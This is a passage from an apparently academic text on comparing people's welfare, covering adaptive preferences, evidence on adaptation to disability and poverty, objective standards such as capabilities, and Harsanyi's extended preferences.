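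Many people who put up with bad conditions haven't changed their preferences. A mother who skips meals so that her children can eat still wants food. LibreTexts describes three mistakes that Khader warns against. Observers may blame a person's psychology when the problem is a lack of options. They may overlook a trade-off, for example by assuming that the mother doesn't mind being hungry. And they may fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture or class.

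### What adapts: choices, satisfaction or rankings

Rosa has an income of 40 thousand, would give up 20 thousand for full health and rates her satisfaction 8 out of 10. Her illness could have affected her choices, her satisfaction or her ranking of lives, and each change would distort a different measure of her welfare.

A person's choices can adapt to her circumstances while her ranking of the options stays the same. If no clinic near her treats her illness, she may stop looking for treatment and spend the money on holidays. An economist who assumed that treatment was available would conclude that she cares more about holidays than about health. The economist would be wrong about which options she had, and could correct the mistake by finding out what she was able to buy.

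Her satisfaction could have adapted, again without any change in her ranking. Perhaps she rates her life an 8 because she has stopped comparing herself with healthy people. She would still give up half her income to be well, so her equivalent income (the income that, with full health, would be just as good for her as her current situation) is still 20 thousand. She remains the worst off of our three people by equivalent income, but is the best off by reported satisfaction.

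If Rosa's ranking itself adapts, her equivalent income changes too. Suppose that after some years, with the same income and health as before, she would give up only 4 thousand for full health. Her equivalent income rises to 36 thousand, above Tomas's 27 thousand and Mina's 24 thousand, and Mina becomes the worst off.

| What has adapted | Rosa would give up for full health (thousands) | Rosa's equivalent income (thousands) | Worst off by equivalent income | Measure at risk |
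|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 20 | 20 | Rosa | Revealed preferences |
| Satisfaction only | 20 | 20 | Rosa | Satisfaction |
| Ranking | 4 | 36 | Mina | Equivalent income, and choices that follow the new ranking |

In practice, the second row can also cause problems for equivalent income when researchers infer people's trade-offs from satisfaction surveys, as Fleurbaey and his co-authors did with the Russian data. If ill people in particular grow more satisfied over time, illness will seem to do them little harm, and researchers will underestimate what ill people would give up to be well.

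### Patients who would still pay for a cure

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe patients much like Rosa. They asked people with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen that empties the bowel into a bag, to imagine having ten years left to live and to say how much of that time they would give up to spend the rest with normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, although these patients' moods were similar to other people's. In another study, dialysis patients and healthy people carried devices that prompted them at random times over a week to record their mood. The two groups' moods differed only slightly, yet earlier research had found that many dialysis patients would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys.

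Healthy people's willingness to make large sacrifices to avoid such conditions doesn't seem to depend on underestimating how well they would cope. To test this, the researchers asked people to think about good and bad events in their own past and how their feelings about them had faded. Afterwards people gave higher ratings to the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But they said they would give up about as much life, or run about the same risk of death, to avoid a disability as people who hadn't done the exercise.

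There is also some evidence that rankings change. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 95 people with colostomies, 100 people whose colostomies had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. They asked each group how much life they would trade to avoid living with a colostomy. An answer of 0.84 means that the respondent considers ten years with a colostomy as good as 8.4 years in full health. The table applies the study's values, as listed by Jeong and Cairns (2016) in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, to a ten-year period.

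| | Value of life with a colostomy | Months given up out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 0.84 | 19 |
| Former patients | 0.64 | 43 |
| Members of the public | 0.63 | 44 |

Both current and former patients had lived with a colostomy, so ignorance can't explain the gap between them. Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients don't remember the experience accurately and rely on a theory of how it must have affected them. Patients' rankings may also adapt while they have the colostomy and change back after they recover, as we would expect of sour grapes under Elster's test. The study can't separate these explanations because it compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Patients whose colostomies could be reversed may also have differed from the others from the start.

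A health service has to use one of these numbers. Giving someone ten years without a colostomy is worth 1.6 years of healthy life based on current patients' answers, but 3.6 based on former patients' answers, so the operation looks more than twice as valuable using the second figure. *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* describes the pattern behind this difference, in which many patients assess life with a disability or disease more positively after several years.

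In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout (2013) interviewed the same 44 Dutch patients with spinal cord injuries three times: soon after admission to a rehabilitation centre, during rehabilitation, and after they went home. Each time, patients marked their health on a line from death to perfect health and said how many of their remaining years they would give up for perfect health.

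| | Soon after admission | During rehabilitation | At home | Second interview, as remembered at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on the line | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Value from trading years | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

At first, the patients would have given up 57% of their remaining years on average, but by the end only 31%. When they looked back at the second interview, their answers about years matched what they had said at the time, but their marks on the line were lower than before. Edelaar-Peeters and Stiggelbout infer that patients had changed how they used the line, which is harder to do with years.

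This is good evidence that trade-offs change after a serious injury, but it doesn't show that the patients' ranking of lives changed. Over the same months they were learning to use wheelchairs and finding new hobbies, so they were valuing a different life. If Rosa learned to manage her illness better, she too would give up less for a cure, and that wouldn't be a case of sour grapes.

### Following people into disability

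Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, measured life satisfaction instead, using a British survey that interviewed the same people every year. They counted people as disabled if sickness or disability kept them from working, and as severely disabled if there was also at least one everyday activity, such as climbing stairs, that they couldn't do. Among 61 people they could follow for at least five years, average satisfaction was about 4.8 on a seven-point scale before the disability, 3.7 in the year it began and 4.1 two years later.

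Their main analysis used the whole survey and adjusted for income, age and other circumstances. The table gives the effect of disability on life satisfaction, estimated with two statistical methods.

| | Newly disabled | Disabled for the previous three years as well |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, each person compared with themselves | −0.41 | −0.20 |
| Severe, each person compared with themselves | −0.60 | −0.41 |
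| Moderate, differences between people also used | −0.63 | −0.77 |
| Severe, differences between people also used | −0.96 | −1.06 |

When they compared each person only with themselves in other years, they found that people with moderate disabilities recovered about half of the initial loss, and people with severe disabilities about a third. When they also compared people with each other, they found no recovery. The psychologist Richard Lucas analysed the same British survey and a German one, using methods closer to the second approach, and concluded that people hardly adapt to disability at all.

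The comparison within each person seems the better test, because people who stay disabled for a long time may have been less satisfied to begin with, and the other method can make this look like a failure to recover. But Oswald and Powdthavee weren't sure that this explained their disagreement with Lucas. The size of the recovery therefore remains uncertain, though even the more favourable estimates show a lasting loss of satisfaction.

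People also get used to improvements. *Hedonic Adaptation to Treatment* studied Ugandan adults with leg or foot disabilities who received orthotic equipment, such as braces. The equipment improved their mobility and physical health, and for a few months they were more satisfied with their lives. After a year their satisfaction had returned to its earlier level. Their aspirations had also changed, including the income they considered sufficient. A government that judged the programme by satisfaction after one year would conclude that it had achieved nothing, even though the patients could move around better.

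If some groups adapt more than others, satisfaction scores will also distort comparisons between them. *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, a more recent British study, raises this as an ethical concern. A health service guided by satisfaction scores would give low priority to conditions that people learn to live with, even if those people would give up as much for a cure as anyone else.

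### Do people get used to poverty?

Sen's argument is mainly about poverty, and the evidence that people adapt to it is weaker. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used surveys of almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. They then compared people's satisfaction before and during 8,115 spells of poverty.

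While people were poor, their satisfaction was about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, and it didn't recover as poverty continued. The exception was women who had been poor for at least five years, whose loss was smaller. This came from women who were 60 or older when they became poor, and Clark and colleagues think it may be connected with widowhood. The overall result was the same when they left out short spells of poverty, so it doesn't seem to arise because resilient people escape poverty sooner. Unemployment didn't explain it either, since fewer than a tenth of the spells began with a job loss.

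A follow-up, *Poverty Profiles and Well-Being* (Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2015), found that people who had been poor were less satisfied even after their incomes recovered.

These results count against the idea that people in rich countries quickly get used to being poor, but they are a weaker test of what Sen had in mind. To compare people with their earlier selves, the researchers had to observe them becoming poor, so they left out anyone who was already poor when first interviewed. Most of the people they studied had known something better and had recently suffered a sharp fall in income. Someone born into poverty in a village where everyone is poor has no richer period to remember, so no survey can compare their satisfaction before and after becoming poor.

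Tania Burchardt's research on people born in Britain in 1970 is more direct evidence on the effects of growing up poor. According to LibreTexts, she found that even among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. We can't tell from this whether the teenagers had stopped wanting an education, wanted one but expected to fail, or needed wages more than their classmates did. David Clark reviewed research in poorer countries and concluded that it gives only limited support to the claim that people adapt to deprivation.

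### Changed feelings or changed words?

When disabled people's scores recover, they may feel better, or they may have changed what they mean by a number. Someone who gave a feeling a 5 before the disability might now give the same feeling a 7, because life is good "considering". Comparing each person's scores over time doesn't correct for this.

Loewenstein and Ubel describe several checks. In one, researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half that the call came from their clinic, and the other half only that it came from a university. Both groups reported the same average life satisfaction, so patients don't seem to have been exaggerating their satisfaction to their doctors. In another, people with diabetes or emphysema and people without these conditions rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff and a long commute to quadriplegia, before rating the illness. Patients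 used the scale much as others did for these circumstances, but they ranked their own illness as less bad relative to the rest, which a general shift in the use of the scale can't explain.

Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people really do adapt. This is convincing for diabetes and emphysema, though the same researchers found elsewhere that older people mean something different by "perfect health" than younger people do. The surveys that follow people over time have no equivalent of the 26 circumstances. Oswald and Powdthavee reply that long-term disability still lowers satisfaction in their data, and that a separate measure of psychological distress also shows a recovery. The lasting drop in satisfaction rules out only a complete change of scale. If people recovered a quarter of their original satisfaction and made up another quarter by giving the same satisfaction a higher score, their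 scores would look the same as if they had recovered half. The distress measure helps more, but it also relies on people's own reports.

For poverty, a changed scale could work in the opposite direction. If poor people gradually lowered their standard for a 6, their scores might stay steady even as they felt worse.

### Should adapted preferences count?

Suppose that Rosa's ranking has adapted, and she would now give up only 4 thousand for full health. The argument for disregarding this new ranking runs as follows:

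1. Some deprived people prefer their conditions to better ones because they have had so few options.
2. Satisfying a preference with this origin doesn't make a person's life go better.
3. So any measure that relies on people's preferences will rate some deprived people as better off than they are.
4. So we should judge how well off people are by a standard that doesn't depend on their preferences.

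The philosopher Harriet Baber denies that the people in the usual examples have the preferences the argument depends on. One of Nussbaum's examples is Jayamma, a woman in Kerala in southern India who carried bricks at a kiln for many years. Only men could move up to better-paid work there, but she didn't protest. Baber would say that Jayamma took the best job she could get and would have preferred a better one if she had thought it possible. If so, a preference theorist can easily explain that she was badly off because she couldn't get what she wanted.

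Baber is probably right about many such cases, and her objection fits Khader's warning about mistaking a lack of options for a state of mind. It works less well for another group Nussbaum describes, women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. They didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme gave them a point of comparison. We could say that they would have preferred clean water all along if they had known more, but this replaces their actual preferences with informed ones. That may be a defence of the theory that welfare is preference satisfaction, but not of a survey that simply asks people what they prefer.

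Baber also argues that even people who have acquired a taste for bad conditions are usually better off getting what they now want. This seems true, but we can't infer from it how well off they are. Rosa may benefit more from 5 thousand in cash than from a cure if she now prefers the cash, and still have a worse life than Mina.

Donald Bruckner objects that people adapt their preferences to what is possible all the time, often sensibly. A fifty-year-old who no longer wants to be an Olympic sprinter isn't making a mistake. If we ignored every preference that had responded to a person's options, we would have few left. He proposes that an adaptive preference has authority if the person endorses it on reflection. The fox's preference fails this test if the fox would be embarrassed to learn where it came from, while Ines's preference for teaching may pass.

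People's reflection may also have adapted to their circumstances. Someone who grew up hearing that women don't need an education may think about it carefully and still agree. Bruckner's test works best when a person knows of other ways to live and has some experience of them. If such a person still endorses the preference, anyone who rejects it has to appeal to a view of the good life that the person doesn't share.

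Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a red herring. He argues that if a preference lacks authority, the reason must be something other than its being adaptive. Suppose, for example, that Rosa has a neighbour, Lena, with the same income and illness. Lena has always cared little about health and, like Rosa, would give up only 4 thousand for a cure. If both women understand their situation and would stand by their rankings, it is hard to see why Rosa's history should make her worse off than Lena.

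One reply is that a preference's history is evidence of a problem, even if it isn't the problem. Preferences formed under deprivation are more likely to rest on ignorance, fear or low self-esteem, so we have more reason to check them. This reply fits Hausman and McPherson's view that preferences are fallible evidence of what benefits a person. But anyone who accepts it must give up premise 2, since an adapted preference that passes the check counts like any other.

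Many disabled people say that their disability doesn't make their lives worse, and others dismiss this testimony as an adaptive preference. Elizabeth Barnes argues that the dismissal assumes what it is supposed to prove, because only someone who already thinks disability is bad has a reason to explain the testimony away. In a hostile society, people could use the same reasoning to dismiss gay people who say they are glad to be gay.

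Some patients would give up years of life to be rid of a colostomy, but this is weak evidence against Barnes. Their answers may partly reflect how other people treat them, or how badly workplaces and public toilets serve them, which Barnes can accept. The answers also vary, and we can't use a median of 18 months to judge a particular patient who wouldn't give up a day. Khader has a better answer to Barnes. She agrees that we can't diagnose an adaptive preference without some standard of flourishing, but she would use a modest one, including adequate food, that people in different cultures can accept. Disability is much more open to dispute, so calling a disabled person's contentment adaptive needs separate support.

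These objections defeat premise 2 as a general claim, but they leave a narrower worry about people who have never known an alternative, or who would change their minds if they had one. Premise 4 doesn't follow either, because we could instead correct such people's rankings for missing information. But it is hard to find out what the corrected rankings would be. LibreTexts notes that researchers can check whether preferences differ systematically by class, caste or gender, but that this may reveal adaptation without showing how to remove it from the data. For Rosa, the corrected figure might be the 20 thousand she would once have given up, or some lower amount that also reflects what she has learned about living with her illness.

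### The charge of paternalism

Anyone who overrules people's preferences about their own lives can be accused of paternalism. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) accepts that her list of capabilities goes against what many women have wanted for themselves. Her main reply is that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free to decide whether to use them. For example, the law must give women the right to vote, but they can choose not to use it.

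This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. Public money spent on a capability that people don't want could have bought something they do want. Nussbaum also concedes that her idea of choice is demanding and stresses critical reasoning in a way that doesn't match how many people live. Adaptation can also defeat the purpose of offering a capability. LibreTexts points out that a woman may wrongly believe an option isn't open to her, or that she shouldn't take it, and observers who assume her choice is free will then do nothing to change her situation.

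Khader wants development workers to talk to the people concerned before deciding anything. A worker who suspects that a group has adaptive preferences should first find out how those preferences affect the group's basic flourishing. If the suspicion holds up, the worker and the group look for a strategy together. Ina Conradie worked in a similar way with women in a South African township. These discussions can uncover a trade-off that an outsider missed, and they let people reject the claim that their preferences are adaptive. But they are slow, and a statistics office can't hold them with a whole population.

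Some of the conflict disappears if we separate who should get help from what help to give. A government could count Rosa's illness as a serious loss when it decides who is worst off, even though she no longer minds it much, and then let her choose between treatment and money. It would still be overriding her judgement when it put her ahead of Mina, and Mina could reasonably complain that Rosa herself doesn't think she needs the help more.

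### Preferences that change within a life

So far we have treated one of Rosa's rankings as genuine and the other as a possible distortion. But people's preferences also change because they grow up, move or have children, and often neither the old ranking nor the new one is a mistake.

Suppose Ines lives in a village on 20 thousand a year and is considering a move to a city, where she would earn the same. By her present ranking, she would need 30 thousand in the city to be as well off as she is now. She moves anyway, to be near a sick relative. Five years later she loves the city, and by her new ranking she would need 30 thousand in the village to be as well off as she is on 20 thousand in the city. Was the move good for her?

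Her earlier ranking puts the village first and her later one puts the city first. We might try to avoid choosing between them by judging each period by the ranking she had at the time. Equivalent income lets us do this, but we have to pick a reference place.

| Ranking used | Reference | Before the move (thousands) | After the move (thousands) | Verdict on the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier ranking for both periods | Village | 20 | Less than 20 | Worse |
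| Later ranking for both periods | Village | 20 | 30 | Better |
| Her ranking at the time | Village | 20 | 30 | Better |
| Her ranking at the time | City | 30 | 20 | Worse |

The last two rows give opposite results from the same facts and rankings. Comparing Ines with her earlier self is as hard as comparing two people with different preferences, and the result again depends on the reference.

Loewenstein and Ubel note that a preference-based measure has trouble with such changes unless it gives some preferences priority over others. Measuring happiness seems to avoid this problem, because we can ask whether Ines was happier before or after. The result is plausible for addiction, since addicts may prefer to keep taking the drug but are less happy than people who never started. It is less plausible for their wine connoisseur, who enjoys an ordinary glass less than a beginner does but wouldn't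 want to go back to being a beginner. And if Ines's satisfaction returns to its usual level wherever she lives, we can't use it to tell which place is better for her.

Knowing why a person's preferences changed can sometimes help decide which ranking should count for more. If Ines prefers the city because she has learned what living there is like, her later ranking rests on better information and should usually count for more. If she would switch back within a year of returning to the village, her preferences just depend on where she lives, and neither ranking deserves more weight. The later ranking deserves particular suspicion when someone else caused the change and benefits from it, as an advertiser or an AI system's developer might. Otherwise they could justify almost anything they did to a person by making the person glad of it afterwards.

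Some philosophers would give more weight to the ranking a person holds for longer. For a permanent disability that begins at thirty, that would usually be the ranking formed afterwards, which the person may hold for fifty years. But the same rule would favour whatever preferences a lifetime of deprivation produces. Someone who applied it to Ines's move but not to the women without clean water would need a reason other than how long each preference lasted.

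## Objective standards: comparing people without their preferences

If we compared people by a standard that didn't depend on anyone's preferences, we wouldn't have to choose between Ines's earlier and later rankings of the village and the city. Many charities already work roughly like this. Food bank volunteers want to know whether people have enough to eat, and don't try to find out how strongly each person wants food compared with everything else.

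In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) calls a standard subjective if it rests only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He thinks we use objective standards when we judge how urgent people's claims are, because subjective ones lead to judgments that most of us find clearly wrong.

### Urgency

Scanlon's best-known example, which G. A. Cohen (1989) discusses in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Suppose a charity can spend £500 on food for this man, on stone for his monument, or on food for a hungry neighbour. The man would rather have the stone than the food, but Scanlon denies that this gives him as strong a claim to it. He may have some claim to help with a project he cares about so much, but it is weaker than a claim to food. A charity that went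 by strength of preference could buy the stone while the neighbour went hungry.

This is a view about what people owe each other, and it doesn't commit Scanlon to an objective theory of welfare. Cohen notes that Scanlon takes welfare to be preference satisfaction. The monument might therefore do more for the man's welfare than a good diet would, and he might have every reason to build it, while other people have much less reason to pay for it. Thomas Nagel made a similar distinction in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argued that anyone has a reason to want your bad headache to end, but that your wish to climb Kilimanjaro gives other people hardly any reason to help you, even if it matters more to you than the headache.

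It is harder to explain why food should count for more. Scanlon found the reasons inconclusive and possibly circular. For example, we might refuse to fund the monument because it isn't urgent, and then say it isn't urgent because people don't owe each other monuments. A better answer is that nearly everyone needs food, whatever else they want to do, while the monument serves one man's project. This answer isn't circular, but it relies on what people in general want, so the standard still depends on preferences, though not on this man's in particular.

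In a later essay, *The moral basis of interpersonal comparisons* (1991), Scanlon separates two common objections to comparing people's welfare. Some critics think the comparisons involve value judgements that have no place in economics or social policy, and others doubt that such comparisons are possible at all. Objective standards help with the second objection, since we can check whether the man is eating properly without knowing how he feels. But they rely openly on the value judgement that his diet matters more than his monument.

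### Expensive tastes

The monument is one case of a wider problem: some people need much more money than others to be satisfied. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a rich man writing his will. His children include a blind child, a playboy with expensive tastes, and a poet with humble needs. To give them equal welfare, he may have to leave extra money to the playboy as well as to the blind child. Most people would accept extra money for the blind child, but not for the playboy just because he needs champagne to be as content as others are with beer.

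Dworkin also considers people's own judgements of how well their lives have gone. In his example, Jack and Jill have the same resources, similar health and equally enjoyable days. Jack thinks any busy life is valuable, while Jill has much higher standards and thinks hers has little value. Dworkin sees no reason to take money from Jack and give it to Jill, because they differ only in their beliefs. He would see things differently if Jill could reasonably regret more about her life than Jack could about his. But people can't reasonably regret not having more than their fair share, so we need a theory of fair shares before we can measure success by reasonable regret. Cohen replies that this theory could define fair shares as those that give people equal opportunities for welfare.

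Dworkin concludes that we should equalise resources, including people's physical and mental powers. He would compensate the blind child for a lack of powers, but would not compensate anyone for their tastes unless the taste is a craving they wish they didn't have.

Arneson (1989) objects in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* that people are only partly responsible for what they want, because nobody fully controls how their preferences form. People can sometimes change their preferences, but this may be difficult, and they may still deserve help until they have had time to adapt. They also don't give up a claim to help by identifying with a preference. Arneson imagines two poor tribes that use different cactuses in their religious ceremonies. If the price of one cactus rises sharply, the tribe that needs it can ask for a larger subsidy and still regard the ceremony as its own.

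Arneson would therefore equalise opportunities for welfare. Roughly, people have equal opportunities if, at the start of adulthood, each could expect the same welfare over a lifetime by choosing prudently. Suppose Ines and Karl can each take a safe career worth 6 units of welfare or a risky one with equal chances of 10 and 2. The risky career has an expected value of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

so it is no better or worse than the safe one on average. If Ines plays safe while Karl gambles and loses, she ends up with 6 and he gets 2, but Arneson sees no injustice in this. He would make adjustments for people who are bad at choosing through no fault of their own, much as guardrails at a cliff edge protect careless visitors.

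Cohen agrees that responsibility is what matters, but he would correct for both low welfare and lack of resources. He calls his view equal access to advantage. The table shows who Cohen thinks would get help under each view.

| Case | Equal welfare | Equal resources (Dworkin) | Equal opportunity for welfare (Arneson) | Equal access to advantage (Cohen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis has trained himself to need fine claret and plovers' eggs | Yes | No | No | No |
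| Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, and can't help hating fishing, which is cheap | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A naturally cheerful man can't walk and needs a wheelchair | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A man moves his arms easily but suffers severe pain afterwards, and needs costly medicine | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Dworkin might say that the pain in the man's arms counts as a handicap because the man wishes he were free of it. Cohen answers that the man should be helped because the pain hurts, which is a fact about his welfare, not his resources.

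Scanlon raises a difficulty for Cohen's view. Someone brought up in a religion that makes them feel guilty didn't choose the guilt, yet it would be odd to compensate them for it. Cohen responds by limiting compensation to disadvantages that people didn't choose and would choose to be without. The believer thinks the guilt is deserved, so they wouldn't choose to lose it. The man with the monument would presumably like it to cost less, so he may have a claim, unless his religion requires the monument because it is expensive.

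Knight (2009) explains in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* that Cohen went further from 2004, holding that people can deserve compensation even for expensive tastes they chose to develop, if those tastes rest on a judgement that something is worthwhile. Cohen argued that asking people to give up such a taste would alienate them from something deep in themselves. He didn't extend this to mere likings, such as his own for Diet Coke. Knight objects that anyone who deliberately develops a taste must see some value in doing so, which leaves few chosen tastes that Cohen could refuse to subsidise. His view then comes close to equality of welfare, which he had rejected. Dworkin made the same charge, arguing that people choose new tastes because of other tastes they didn't choose.

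These objections suggest that the history of a taste can't by itself settle how much weight the taste should get. Scanlon would look instead at what the person has a taste for. He thinks we give expensive tastes little weight because people might never have developed them, so they are peripheral to human life in general. Cohen replies that many people have no religion, yet religious claims seem urgent. Scanlon answers that religion, or something like it, is central to everyone's life. But if this only means that everyone has something that matters greatly to them, the standard depends on people's preferences again.

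### Capabilities and functionings

Sen looks for a measure between the goods people have and the satisfaction they get from them. Suppose Ines and Karl each get 2,000 calories a day, but Karl does heavy physical work and needs 3,000. Karl is undernourished and Ines is not, even though they have the same amount of food and may report the same satisfaction if Karl has got used to being hungry.

Sen uses the term "functionings" for the things a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. A person's capability is the range of functionings they could achieve. Someone who fasts and someone who starves for lack of food may be equally undernourished, but only the person fasting could eat. Sen would usually compare people's capabilities.

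Cohen agrees with Sen that we should look at what goods do for people, rather than at the goods themselves or the satisfaction people get from them, but he thinks "capability" is too narrow a word for this. Goods can benefit people without enabling them to do anything. Clean water keeps a baby healthy, for example, though the baby makes no choice about it. We may therefore have to measure some functionings directly, especially for people who can't make their own choices.

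Sen has declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities. Nussbaum's list has ten:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, including freedom from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, or the ability to plan one's own life
- affiliation with other people
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

She wants governments to bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, and doesn't accept extra play as a substitute for missing health care.

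### The weighting problem

To compare two people who are each ahead in different parts of life, we need to decide how much each part counts. Suppose researchers score three people from 0 to 10 on health, education and friendship, then combine the scores using two alternative sets of weights. Set A gives half the weight to health, set B gives half to education, and each set splits the rest equally between the other two.

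| | Health | Education | Friendship | Total with set A | Total with set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6.75 | 5.5 |
| Karl | 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6.75 |
| Omar | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.5 |

For example, Ines's total with set A is

0.5 × 9 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.75

Ines is better off than Karl with set A and worse off with set B, though the researchers agree about every fact of their lives. Measuring objective conditions doesn't solve this weighting problem, because measuring someone's health doesn't show how much education would make up for a loss of health. Someone also has to decide whether a rise from 4 to 8 in the education score is as large as the same rise in the health score.

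Arneson thinks Sen faces a deeper version of the problem. People have countless capabilities, including the ability to trek to the South Pole or eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk, and most of these don't matter to them. Arneson sees no good reason to count some and ignore others apart from the preferences people would have after careful, well-informed thought. Anyone who counts a capability that a person would consider worthless even after such thought must rely on perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are better whatever people think of them. He considers this view indefensible. In a note, however, he concedes that a preference theory may need an account of healthy preference formation that doesn't rest on preferences. If so, he can't rule out objective judgements completely.

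Nussbaum's minimum levels also need weights to produce a full ranking. Suppose the minimum is 6 for each part of life, and Ines falls short in education and friendship, while Karl falls short only in health. Counting shortfalls puts Karl ahead, but treating a shortfall in friendship as equal to one in health is itself a choice of weights.

Sen accepts that some comparisons will have no answer, writing that "incompleteness is not an embarrassment." Omar has the lowest score for every part of life, so he is worst off with any positive weights. We can sometimes rank Ines and Karl too without agreeing on exact weights. If friendship keeps a quarter of the weight, Ines is ahead whenever health has more than about 41%. People who would give health between 45% and 60% can therefore agree that she is better off than Karl. If some of them would give it only 30%, they can't agree on how to rank Ines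 and Karl, but they can still agree that Omar is worst off.

This is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of people and leaves others unranked. It is often enough to identify those in the worst conditions, who tend to be badly off in several ways at once. It is less useful for choosing between people who each have one serious problem.

### Whose judgement counts?

Suppose Ines cares most about education, so she ranks lives by set B, while a government uses set A. If she moved from her present life to one with the same scores as Karl's, her official score would fall from 6.75 to 6, even though she would prefer the new life. Officials who treated this score as a measure of her welfare would be overriding her judgement about her own life. According to Decancq and colleagues, one of Sen's complaints about measures of happiness is that they neglect people's reflection on what makes their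 lives valuable. Ines could make the same complaint about set A. Giving each person their own weights would meet her objection, but researchers would then need a way to compare totals based on different weights.

Scanlon's distinction between reasons and claims helps with part of this. A government can treat health as more urgent than education when it sets priorities for public help, and still accept that Ines has good reason to choose education. She remains free to make the exchange at her own expense. The monument builder is also free to skip meals to buy stone, as long as his neighbours don't have to pay for it.

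If the government raises taxes to build a clinic when Ines would rather have a college, it can justify this by saying that other people need the clinic more urgently. To say that the clinic is better for Ines, it would need some reason to think her ranking is mistaken. The objection that objective standards override people's judgement is therefore much stronger against standards of welfare than against standards for claims. It is also weaker for food and relief from severe pain, which nearly everyone wants, than for education or play.

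Rosa is better off than Tomas if we compare only their income and health, but comparing their equivalent incomes can reverse that order. Mina is healthier than both but has less money, so we can't rank her against them without weighting health against income. A health service that judged claims only by the urgency of the illness would treat Rosa and Tomas alike, even though Rosa cares far more than Tomas about being cured.

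## Comparing people by imagining being each of them

Rosa, Tomas and Mina might all reject the weights that an objective standard gives to health and income. A preference theorist would instead start from a preference that already compares people. Would you rather be Rosa, with her income, her illness and her strong dislike of being ill, or Tomas, with his? Most people can make some sense of this question, and anyone who answers it expresses an extended preference.

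### What a single ranking can do

Greaves and Lederman explain the idea with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Anyone, including Makena and Laurence, can also rank four possibilities: being Makena and eating meat, being Makena and eating fish, being Laurence and eating meat, and being Laurence and eating fish. Being Makena or Laurence includes having that person's preferences.

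Suppose Ines ranks all four, and also ranks gambles between them. We can then put the four on a scale from 0 to 1, as we did with her three jobs.

| Ines's utility from | Meat | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| Being Makena | 1 | 0 |
| Being Laurence | 0.6 | 0.9 |

This gives us a level comparison, because Makena with meat ranks above Laurence with fish. If differences in utility measure differences in welfare (Bernoulli's hypothesis), it also gives us a unit comparison. Getting the preferred dish is worth 1 to Makena and 0.3 to Laurence. All four numbers are on Ines's scale, so we don't have to match one person's unit to another's.

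The economist John Harsanyi introduced this approach in 1953 and used it to defend utilitarianism. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, describes his impartial observer, who judges a society while having an equal chance of being any of its members. Suppose the kitchen can serve only one dish tonight. An observer with Ines's preferences would work out the expected utility of each:

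- Meat: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8
- Fish: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

The expected utility is the average of the two people's utilities, so the observer makes the same choice as a utilitarian who maximises average welfare. The observer has to imagine having each person's tastes, education and values as well as their circumstances, which Harsanyi called "imaginative empathy". Harsanyi's separate theorem about adding up utilities doesn't involve an observer.

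But these numbers depend on Ines's preferences. If Karl would rather be Laurence with fish than Makena with meat, he will reach a different conclusion about who is better off, and we have no reason to prefer Ines's answer to his.

### Do the same causes produce the same ranking?

Harsanyi answered that Ines and Karl would agree if we described the possibilities fully. Suppose Ines would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, while Karl would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Something in their genes or upbringing must have caused this difference, since people shaped by exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. Harsanyi proposed adding these causes to the descriptions, so that each possibility includes a life, the tastes that go with it and the causes of those tastes. He thought Ines and Karl would have to rank these fuller possibilities the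 same way.

The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm made a similar argument and called the shared ranking a "fundamental preference". Arrow suggested that if we count both wine and the ability to enjoy it among a person's goods, everyone should have the same utility function. If they were right, we could use a single ranking to make every comparison between people.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, objects that this argument confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose that the weight you give to comfort, as opposed to excitement, depends on your age. It is 30% at thirty and 70% at seventy. With *c* for comfort, *e* for excitement and *t* for age, your utility might be

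(*t*/100) × log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) × log *e*

If we divide this formula by *t*/100, we get a second one that ranks lives the same way at any given age. The table applies both formulas to a comfortable life, with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, and an exciting life, with 40 and 60.

| | Comfortable life at 30 | Exciting life at 30 | Comfortable life at 70 | Exciting life at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
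| First formula | 3.81 | 3.97 | 3.97 | 3.81 |
| Second formula | 12.70 | 13.24 | 5.68 | 5.44 |

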